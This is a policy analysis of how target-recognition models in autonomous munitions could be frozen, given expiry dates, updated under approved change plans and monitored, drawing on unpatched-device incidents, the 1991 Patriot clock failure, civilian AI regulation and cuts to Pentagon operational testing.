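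Many other devices remained exposed. Mirai's author had published the source code in September 2016, and other groups extended it. The researchers found 371 different passwords in its variants. German and British authorities prosecuted the man behind the Deutsche Telekom attack, and Mirai's original authors pleaded guilty in the United States, but the code stayed in circulation. Ten years after the first infections, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described a new botnet built on the same framework.

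### A flaw in a chip and a flaw in a pump

On September 27, 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a way to break into iPhones through the bootrom, the first code that runs when the phone starts. The flaw affected Apple chips from the A5 to the A11, which were in every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017) and in hundreds of millions of devices in all, according to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019). Apple couldn't fix the flaw with a software update because the bootrom is read-only. Only a different chip would remove it, according to SlashGear's *iOS checkm8 Exploit Promises Unpatchable Jailbreaks With Some Caveats*, and Apple's newer phones already had one.

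Phones with the checkm8 flaw had been on sale for eight years when axi0mX published it, and each affected phone keeps the flaw until its owner throws the phone away. Even so, checkm8 caused far less damage than Mirai, probably because an attacker must have the phone in hand to use it. Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) added that point after speaking with axi0mX.

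That limit protects a phone in its owner's pocket better than it protects a munition, since some munitions land in enemy territory without exploding. If the start-up code has a flaw like checkm8, an enemy with one captured munition might be able to copy its target-recognition model and test disguises against it. The army could fix the flaw in the thousands of munitions still in its depots only by replacing their chips.

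The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Medtronic's MiniMed 508, a small computerized pump that delivers insulin through a tube under the skin, in 1999. The pump accepted some commands by radio. Twenty years later, the FDA notice *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* warned that a stranger nearby could connect to the 508 and some later Paradigm pumps, then deliver too much insulin or stop the supply, either of which can be dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10, MedTech Dive reported. An FDA recall record lists the device's design as the cause.

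Medtronic couldn't update the pumps, so it recalled them on June 27, 2019, and offered other models to the estimated 4,000 US patients who used them, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). No attacker is publicly known to have harmed a patient through the flaw. The recall was feasible because few patients used the pumps and doctors could reach them. Some Paradigm pumps with newer software weren't affected, so patients had to check both the model and the software version.

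### Routers that nobody replaced

In March 2026 XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, found malware on old home routers and named it AryStinger. It had infected at least 4,300 of them, and the number was still rising, according to The Hacker News (2026). About three-quarters were D-Link DIR-850Ls. The malware got in through two flaws with catalogue numbers from 2013 and 2016. *4,300+ Outdated Routers Hijacked in Stealthy Spy Infrastructure by AryStinger malware* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the routers used chips that were common between 2012 and 2015 and had received no updates since. Some owners had therefore been exposed for at least ten years.

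AryStinger's operator uses the routers to scan for targets and to hide where attacks come from. No patch is coming, so the advice is to throw the routers away. A second version of AryStinger attacks QNAP storage devices through a flaw that QNAP fixed in November 2025, five months before that version appeared, so devices whose owners had already installed the patch could not be infected through it.

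Attackers can also disable a working update path. AVrecon, another router malware, sometimes used a router's own update feature to install altered software that contained the malware and silently blocked all later updates. The FBI considers such routers "essentially permanently infected". A criminal service called SocksEscort sold access to about 369,000 devices infected with AVrecon between 2020 and March 2026, when police in several countries shut it down. The IRS (2026), which took part in the investigation, gives the same figure as a count of internet addresses. A home router's address can change, so the number of devices was probably lower.

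Criminals target old routers because the devices stay useful for so long. When US prosecutors took down two similar services in May 2025, they alleged that the operators had earned about $46 million over 20 years, according to The Record's *Three Russians, one Kazakhstani charged in takedown of Anyproxy and 5socks botnets*. State hackers also use old routers. In July 2026, agencies in several countries urged organisations to replace outdated equipment that Russian hackers were exploiting, according to Vargas's *Russian hackers keep finding their way into critical networks through neglected routers* (2026).

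### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 other people. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that the Patriot battery defending the area never fired. A later version of the system made the opposite error in 2003, when it shot down two allied aircraft.

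GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the computer's clock. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software converted the count to seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost a little time with every tick. After detecting a missile, the radar used the time and the missile's speed to decide where to look next. For a missile at about 2,000 metres a second, an error of ε seconds moved that search window by

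shift ≈ 2,000 × ε metres

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The radar lost its target when the window had shifted by half its size, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army had known about the error for two weeks. Israeli crews recorded data from their own Patriots, and on February 11 the programme office learned from them that the window shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. American commanders had declined to attach recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Engineers released corrected software on February 16, but arranging transport to every site in a war zone took ten days. The software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the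 attack.

The crew could have removed the error without any new software. Restarting the computer set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. On February 21 the programme office did warn users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but it didn't say how long was too long. The Israeli figures gave the answer with one multiplication:

8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours

Nobody in the Army made the calculation, because officials assumed that crews never ran the system that long. Its designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. Restarting the battery every eight hours would have kept it able to track the Scud, and an instruction to do so could have reached Dhahran by message long before the software arrived by air. Even with the right track, the battery could still have missed, so a restart might not have saved the soldiers.

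### Laws on passwords, support and reporting

Britain's product security rules took effect on April 29, 2024. They apply to consumer products that connect to the internet or a network, and they ban the shared default passwords that Mirai exploited. Makers must also give the public a way to report flaws and must state how long they will supply security updates. The rules don't set a minimum period, so a maker can comply by stating a very short one.

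The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter. Most of its duties begin in December 2027. Makers must then handle a product's security flaws for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter, as the law firm Matheson explains. The European Commission says in its guidance that "five years is a floor, not a default", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after the product goes on sale.

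The duty to report exploited flaws took effect first, on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The reporting duty also covers products that went on sale before the law and continues after support ends, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The maker's duty to deal with the flaw ends with the support period.

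The law would have only partly helped the owners of those D-Link routers. If a shop sold one in 2015 with five years of support, the maker could have stopped patching it in 2020, six years before AryStinger appeared. The maker would have had to report the attacks when it learned of them, but it would not have had to repair the router.

Neither law covers the example munition, because Britain's rules concern consumer goods and the EU act exempts products made exclusively for defence. An army would have to write similar terms into its contracts. Five years would be too short for a munition that may spend 15 years in a crate.

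### Expiry dates for target models

Armies already give missiles a shelf life because batteries and rocket motors age. A target model also goes out of date, but inspecting the weapon does not reveal this. An expiry date for the model would make the army decide whether it is still good enough, instead of leaving crews to assume it is.

The release office could put an expiry date in the signed model file, and the munition would check it before launch. After that date, the munition would not pick targets by itself unless the army had renewed the model. The army could renew the model without retraining it. Testers would run the same frozen model on recent footage and issue a later date if it still met the standard.

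The earlier calculation about countermeasures gives a rough way to set the date. If a model lasts m weeks on average before a countermeasure defeats it, and the army wants at least a probability q that this has not happened yet, the model should expire after

T = m × ln(1/q)

For q = 0.8, T is about 0.22 × m. A model that would last 260 weeks on average in peacetime should expire after 58 weeks. If war cuts that average to 8 weeks, it should expire after about 12 days. The army must be able to move the expiry date earlier when fighting starts, so the date cannot be fixed permanently in the chip. Crews should also confirm the date themselves at launch, because a clock can drift or stop during years in storage and an enemy can fake satellite time signals.

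A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons provides a precedent for weapons that stop working without anyone returning to them. It requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days.

The expiry date may pass during a battle, when a crew has no other weapons. An override would solve that, but crews who use it every week will stop treating the date as a warning. It seems better to limit how an expired munition can be used. While the radio link holds, an operator could choose each target, and the model would only help to steer. Without a link, the munition could still attack a fixed position that the crew picked before launch.

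The failure at Dhahran suggests a second kind of limit, on running time. The longest-flying loitering munitions stay up for more than 14 hours, and a 40-minute test won't reveal an error that builds up slowly. Testers should run the munition's computer for longer than its longest flight and tell crews, in hours, any limit they find.

The other civilian remedies need more adjustment to work for weapons. The FBI advises owners to isolate devices that can't run security software from the rest of their network. A munition in radio silence is already cut off from networks, but its camera still takes in whatever the enemy puts in front of it. The equivalent of isolation for a target-recognition model would be to use old versions only where few civilians are present.

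An inventory matters here, as it did with the pumps, because people have to know whether theirs is one of the faulty ones. That gets harder when an army gives munitions to an ally. If it passes on 1,000 of its 4,000 and later finds that the model misclassifies a common farm trailer as a tank, it needs a contact who can find those 1,000 and stop their use. A contract could copy the EU's 24-hour warning and require the maker to notify every army that holds the weapon.

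The army should also plan for the munition's retirement when it buys it. Medtronic had newer pumps to offer its patients, but the owners of old routers mostly had to notice the problem and buy a replacement themselves. A depot commander with no money for new munitions will be tempted to keep renewing the old model, even if its scores on recent footage are falling.

### Where the comparison fails

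These cases are a biased sample, because people write about the products that went wrong. Many unpatched devices have probably never been attacked. The cases show how long a flaw can last, but not how likely a given flaw is to do harm.

A software flaw can also often be identified exactly. GAO's auditors could calculate the Patriot's clock error to a ten-thousandth of a second for any running time, and they checked the Army's correction by redoing the calculation. A patch that gives every device a unique password completely defeats Mirai's original method. But a target model has no single faulty line to correct, retraining it to remove one mistake can add others, and no new version will remove every mistaken identification.

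Attacks on target-recognition models spread much more slowly than Mirai, which could double in 76 minutes because one infected device could attack others anywhere on the internet. A new disguise for tanks spreads only as fast as crews can fit it, so an army usually has more time to respond than Deutsche Telekom did.

Finally, a hijacked router can serve criminals for years, while a one-way munition can strike at most once. The harm from a flaw therefore depends on how many munitions an army launches before it learns of the flaw and grounds the rest, not on how long they sit in storage. But a crew can't shut off a munition in flight the way an owner can unplug a router after learning it is infected.

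## How civilian regulators treat locked and learning models

Makers of hospital software can usually change it, whereas the makers of those routers and pumps often had no way to change them. Medical regulators have therefore had to decide how far a model may change after approval. Aviation authorities, road authorities and EU lawmakers face the same question. Nearly all of them approve a frozen model, then let the maker replace it under controls.

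### Locked and adaptive medical devices

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker that wants to change the device significantly normally files a new submission. This process suits an insulin pump better than a model that engineers could retrain every month. The FDA published a discussion paper on the problem in 2019.

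The agency distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, according to MedDeviceGuide's *AI ML medical device regulatory guide*, while an adaptive one changes its behaviour as it takes in patient data. Being locked is slightly stricter than having fixed parameters, because a model that adapts only its outputs, as with the LAME method described earlier, is frozen but not locked.

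The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, including 1,230 for radiology, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, an October 2026 review, describes most medical AI in use as effectively locked. No authorised device is publicly known to change its own parameters while doctors are using it.

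### What frozen models lose between hospitals

In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much performance can be lost by locking a model. They trained models to find a collapsed lung in chest X-rays at three American hospitals: Stanford in California, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They then tested each model at the other two, retrained it on 5,000 images from the new hospital, and tested it again at both the original hospital and the new one.

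Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Trained at | Retrained for | Score at the new hospital, before and after | Score at the original hospital, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
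| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

The NIH model did worst when tested elsewhere, with its score falling to 0.645 in Boston. Wu and colleagues put the largest loss at 0.18, although the scores they list imply about 0.2. Stanford's model lost only about 0.03 at each of the other two hospitals. A frozen model therefore does not always do badly in a new place, but nobody knows whether it will until someone tests it there.

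Retraining improved performance at the new hospital every time, by 0.075 on average. But it lowered performance at the original hospital by an average of 0.176, and in five of the six cases the drop was larger than the gain. This is catastrophic forgetting in a realistic setting. Wu and colleagues adjusted all the weights and retrained only on images from the new hospital, so a careful team would probably have seen a smaller drop. But a munition that trained on whatever it flew over would be retraining in much the same way as they did.

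A health service can avoid the problem by giving each hospital its own version of the model. That is harder for a munition, which may cross snow, bare fields and a town in one flight.

These figures compare performance between hospitals, not over time. Wu and colleagues mention one case of decline over time but give no figure for it. Early computer aids for reading mammograms improved detection in trials, but later studies found limited benefit, partly because clinics had switched from film to digital images and partly because doctors used the aids differently. For a munition, the comparison between hospitals is probably more useful anyway, since an army that trains on its own ranges and fights abroad also changes location.

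### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits along with the device. If FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the changes in the plan without asking again. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts.

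One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The table outlines plans for that software and for the example munition.

| Part of the plan | Patient monitor | Example munition |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications (what will change) | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Retraining on new camouflage, with the same list of targets |
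| Modification protocol (how the maker will develop, test and release the change) | Separate test data; significantly fewer false alarms; sensitivity within a set margin of the original | Separate test images; a set margin for tanks found and a stricter one for buses; range flights |
| Impact assessment (benefits, risks and remedies) | Fewer needless alarms, weighed against missed emergencies | More tanks found under nets, weighed against new mistakes about civilian vehicles |

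Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the software catches. FDA leaves the numbers in its example blank, so suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and testers replay 1,000 recorded emergencies. The original model caught 900. The retrained one misses 25 of those but catches 20 that the original missed, which makes 895, a drop of 0.5 points. The standard error of that difference is

√(25 + 20 − (25 − 20)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0067

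or 0.67 points. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of about 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8. All of it is inside the 3-point margin, so the new version passes. With only 100 emergencies in the same proportions, the interval would stretch to a loss of 4.7 points and the version would fail. A maker that tests too little pays for it, which is how such a rule should work.

In FDA's example, each updated version is compared with the original device, so small losses can't add up unnoticed over many updates. Directive 3000.09 uses the same baseline but doesn't specify a margin.

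A plan doesn't cover abilities that a model gains unexpectedly through retraining. If the retrained monitor turned out to predict instability before it begins, the maker would need a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing it. Similarly, an engineer who retrained the munition's model on camouflage and found that it now recognised artillery could not simply add artillery to the target list. A maker that departs from its plan also risks legal action, including seizure of its products.

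FDA will consider plans for online learning. Its guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning". The agency suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go and talk to it early. It also asks how they will track harm after each update and whether they can return to an earlier version. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

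### One plan in use, and how few there are

Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares that version with a second one that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, testing both on the same 300 patients. The research team includes staff of the software's maker.

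The new version detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one. It wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, compared with 29. Differences that small could easily be chance, but the plan required only that the new version not be worse by more than 10 percentage points. The interval for sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The maker kept the old model for the 29 of the 300 patients whose lung capacity had not been measured.

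A 10-point margin is generous, and an army should not accept anything like it for mistakes about buses. Testing on the same 300 patients compares two versions fairly, but as with the munition's test images, the test will become less reliable if the maker keeps reusing them.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a survey of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4 percent) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers could not identify what was keeping makers from using these plans.

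Reported retraining was rare even before that. Wu and colleagues examined 416 devices in FDA records up to mid-2023 and found that 101 had been updated, but retraining on new data was reported for only 6. Most updates added features or new uses. The typical gap before an update was 17 months, compared with 24 days in the munition's retraining cycle. The records omit changes too small to need a submission, and the makers of 22 devices did not explain their changes. The true number of retrained devices is therefore probably higher than 6, but it would have to be many times higher for frequent retraining to be normal in medicine.

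### Medical rules in China, Japan and Europe

China's device regulator is stricter and currently does not allow models to learn in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A maker can retrain a model on new data, but has to apply again if the model's performance differs from that of the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise the maker handles the change through its own quality system.

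Under that test, a drop in accuracy is more likely to count as minor when the maker uses fewer test images, a weakness that FDA's margin avoids. A drop from 95 to 92 percent is not significant on 200 images, so the change counts as minor, but the same drop is significant on 2,000. Unless the regulator also sets the number of test images, a maker that wants to avoid a new application has a reason to use fewer.

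Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* notes that EU device law has no explicit provision for algorithms that learn after release. A proposed reform would introduce change plans in the EU too, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* finds that they would not accommodate open-ended learning.

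### Aircraft

Neither of the main aviation authorities, EASA and the FAA, has a route to approve a model that learns in flight. EASA's current guidance is for frozen models, and the FAA leaves learning systems to research. The FAA worries that such systems may adapt in ways that make them perform worse, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile" (quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, Military & Aerospace Electronics).

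The FAA wants to begin with less critical uses and adjust its methods as it learns from them. It already has some experience with learned systems. Engineers used machine learning to develop the risk models in ACAS X, the newer standard for collision avoidance between aircraft, but the learning took place before installation.

The FAA also holds the designer responsible for what an AI system does, and warns against talking about AI as if it were a colleague who could share the blame. This is straightforward for a frozen model, because the designer chose its final parameters, but the designer of a model that learns in service would have to answer for parameters that did not exist when the aircraft left the factory. Few companies would accept that responsibility without tight limits on the learning, and their reluctance may do as much as any rule to keep models frozen.

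EASA's November 2025 proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and it includes both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In unsupervised learning, developers train the model on examples without labels. The term does not mean that the model trains itself in the air.

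EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appeared to have issued binding rules for a model that keeps learning in service. The FAA's public roadmap was apparently still the first version, from 2024.

### Driverless vehicles

Road regulators rely much more on what happens after release. On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July as its effective date, which would be unusually quick for a UN regulation.

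According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life, show that their simulators are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform. They must also write a safety case. In March, the co-chair of the drafting group told delegates that the rules relied more on these requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles also require manufacturers to report on vehicles in service.

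Software changes come under an older UN regulation, No. 156. A carmaker needs a certified process for managing updates and must check whether each one affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker must go back to them before releasing the update. The details for driverless vehicles are unfinished, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists system updates and in-service monitoring among the topics for further work.

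Monitoring can supply evidence that no test programme could. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 30 miles a day, takes about three months to cover the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for. The public bears the risk while the evidence comes in, so the manufacturer must make a reasonable case first and report problems afterwards. By contrast, 4,000 munitions that each fly for 40 minutes produce fewer than 2,700 hours of flight, and most of their recordings are destroyed.

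### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act allows for systems that keep learning, and its definition of an AI system includes those that adapt after deployment. A provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in medicine or policing, must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider described in the documents for the first assessment don't count. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* compares this rule with the FDA's plans and notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be.

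Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs become part of the data it learns from. The example munition would have this problem if it trained on its own labels.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

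The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore will not apply to the munition, but a defence ministry could copy its provisions into a contract.

### What a weapon out of contact lacks

Civilian practice follows a rough pattern: the model is frozen in use, the maker plans changes and gets them approved, and monitoring catches what the tests missed. The sources support some parts of this better than others. Models in use are mostly frozen, but the law often permits learning in use. FDA and the EU AI Act both provide for it, while China's device regulator forbids it. Planned change is still uncommon, at least in medicine, where a frozen model is more likely to stay as it is than to be replaced by a retrained one.

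Monitoring is central to the new driving rules but less settled for medical devices. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress asked FDA whether the agency needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release. In September 2025, FDA was still asking the public how best to measure that performance.

An army can freeze the munition's model and write a change plan for it fairly easily, since both happen in the depot. Monitoring is harder because it requires finding out whether the model was right. A hospital often learns this eventually. For Fibresolve, 94.7 percent of the patients had surgical tissue that doctors could examine. An army has more difficulty checking, because a munition's target is usually wrecked and several kilometres behind enemy lines.

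A doctor also decides how to use the medical software's output. Fibresolve misses more than half of the patients with the disease and wrongly flags 12 percent of the others, but it can still be useful because a specialist weighs its output against the rest of the evidence. A munition that attacked 12 percent of the civilian vehicles it inspected would be a disaster. A model that acts alone therefore needs a much lower error rate than most authorised medical software, and there are fewer opportunities to check that the rate has stayed low.

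Hospitals can also switch off a faulty model the day they learn of the fault. An enemy changes his vehicles to defeat the software that identifies them, whereas nobody buys a new X-ray machine to defeat the software that reads its images.

An army that borrows change plans from medicine should also require the monitoring that comes with them. The plans let the FDA check fewer changes itself partly because manufacturers must keep monitoring their devices. Without monitoring, the army needs more evidence before deployment or must restrict the weapon to places where a mistake would hurt few people.

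The reconnaissance drones suggested earlier for collecting footage could also restore some of the monitoring. If 20 drones each inspect 300 vehicles a day, analysts have 6,000 labels to check. At 10 seconds each, that is about 17 hours of work a day, enough for two or three people. The analysts would notice within days if the model began to mistake harvesters for tanks. But the drones would fly mostly where they were likely to survive, and they would film vehicles from a steady height instead of from a dive.

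## Whether the Pentagon has the capacity to keep testing

Under a change plan, people must check each new version of the example munition. In the US military, the services run most weapon tests, and the operational test office makes sure the tests are realistic. Congress created that office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests (Office of Senator Warren, 2026, letter to Hegseth). The office has lost most of its civilian posts since May 2025, while the Pentagon has been pushing to field autonomous weapons faster.

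### The cut to the operational test office

Hegseth's May 27, 2025 order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that delayed the fielding of weapons. He expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year.

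Published figures for the size of the cut differ because some are based on authorised posts and others on actual staff. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Going from 126 posts to 30 is a cut of 76 percent. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 uniformed personnel, so going to a staff of 45 is a cut of just over half.

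The office later regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorised civilian posts by unit:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
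| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because it leaves out directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One of the abolished directorates handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Of the units in the table, land warfare lost the largest share of its posts. It is also the unit most likely to oversee a munition like the example.

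Even at $250,000 each, the 96 civilian posts would cost $24 million a year, less than a tenth of the promised $300 million saving. Most of the rest presumably comes from contractors and other test spending, so a count of civilian posts may understate what the office lost. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, had supplied analysts and managed the test data. GAO found that the office had trouble accessing the data for about two months after work on the institute's contract stopped.

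### More programmes for each tester

The list of weapons the office oversees also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because their tests were finished or the department had cancelled them, and the office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. But the staff shrank faster than the list, so the number of programmes for each authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 before the cut to 3.8 in January 2026.

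Action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in areas they did not know well. One of these areas was electronic warfare, where militaries have gone furthest with adaptation in the field. The officers thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO reported no confirmed case, though such a shortfall would be hard to find afterwards.

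Cheap drones may get less oversight than these figures suggest. The department can buy weapons through the "middle tier of acquisition", a shortened process for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. If an army bought the example munition this way, Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic tests, but the office might not check them.

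### What Congress has done

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". In the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the department to request enough money each year for the office to carry out its legal duties. The department's next request would have cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang. The reduction of almost 80 percent cited in Warren's letter refers to the 2025 reorganisation. The department can claim to have obeyed the law if it believes a much smaller office can do the job. Congress also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so as of May 2026.

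By July 31, 2026, the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The reports matter because a known fault can go unfixed, as with Patriot before 2003, and a public report at least lets people outside the programme ask why.

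Section 212 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated December 8, 2026, takes up two of these complaints. One is about the availability of the annual reports, and the other is about the office's deputy directors, who lost their senior rank in the reorganisation. That rank had given them more weight in arguments with the generals and admirals who run weapon programmes.

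The office's money depends on a separate appropriations bill. Congress had not settled defence spending for 2027 by November 23, nearly eight weeks into the fiscal year, according to Beinart (2026), in *Coons*. The promised saving of $300 million is only about 0.03 percent of the administration's $1.07 trillion request, a figure from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

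### The officials' case for faster testing

Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Keeping a useful munition in trials for two extra years also endangers the soldiers who go without it. This is a good argument for accepting the risk of faults that crews will notice and report, but a weaker one for faults they never see.

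The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, proposes reducing or even abolishing the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Testers would use data from every stage, including the contractor's trials and early use by troops, to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Simulation would cover combat conditions that testers cannot reproduce on a range, provided they keep comparing its predictions with physical tests.

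Much of this is sensible, and the Angry Kitten jamming pod showed that a service can change software and fly it again the next day. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also found that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly. But GAO also recommends involving testers early, which means they must be available before the weapon is finished. By August 2026, according to Warren's letter, the department had not acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations. The test office's own report calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test infrastructure and for a workforce with deep technical expertise. It is hard to see how the office can make the faster system work with about a third of its former civilian posts.

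Relying more on contractors' data also risks leaving gaps in testing. If the maker of the example munition tests it mainly on tanks, someone outside the company has to notice the gap and have the authority to ask for more flights.

### Orders to move faster

In January 2026 Hegseth issued two memoranda on AI and innovation. The AI memo included the line "speed wins" and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). It also made the Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for "eliminating blockers", meaning policies and other barriers to experimenting with AI and fielding it. A slow test could count as a blocker even if it was useful.

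The second memo confirmed Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as the department's sole chief technology officer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Michael oversees six organisations, including the AI office and the Test Resource Management Center, which plans test ranges and facilities. The AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Directive 3000.09 also requires three officials, including the holder of Michael's post, to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. One official therefore has to promote AI, provide the means to test it and help decide whether a weapon is ready for development. This arrangement may reduce delays, but it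 leaves fewer senior officials whose job is to object.

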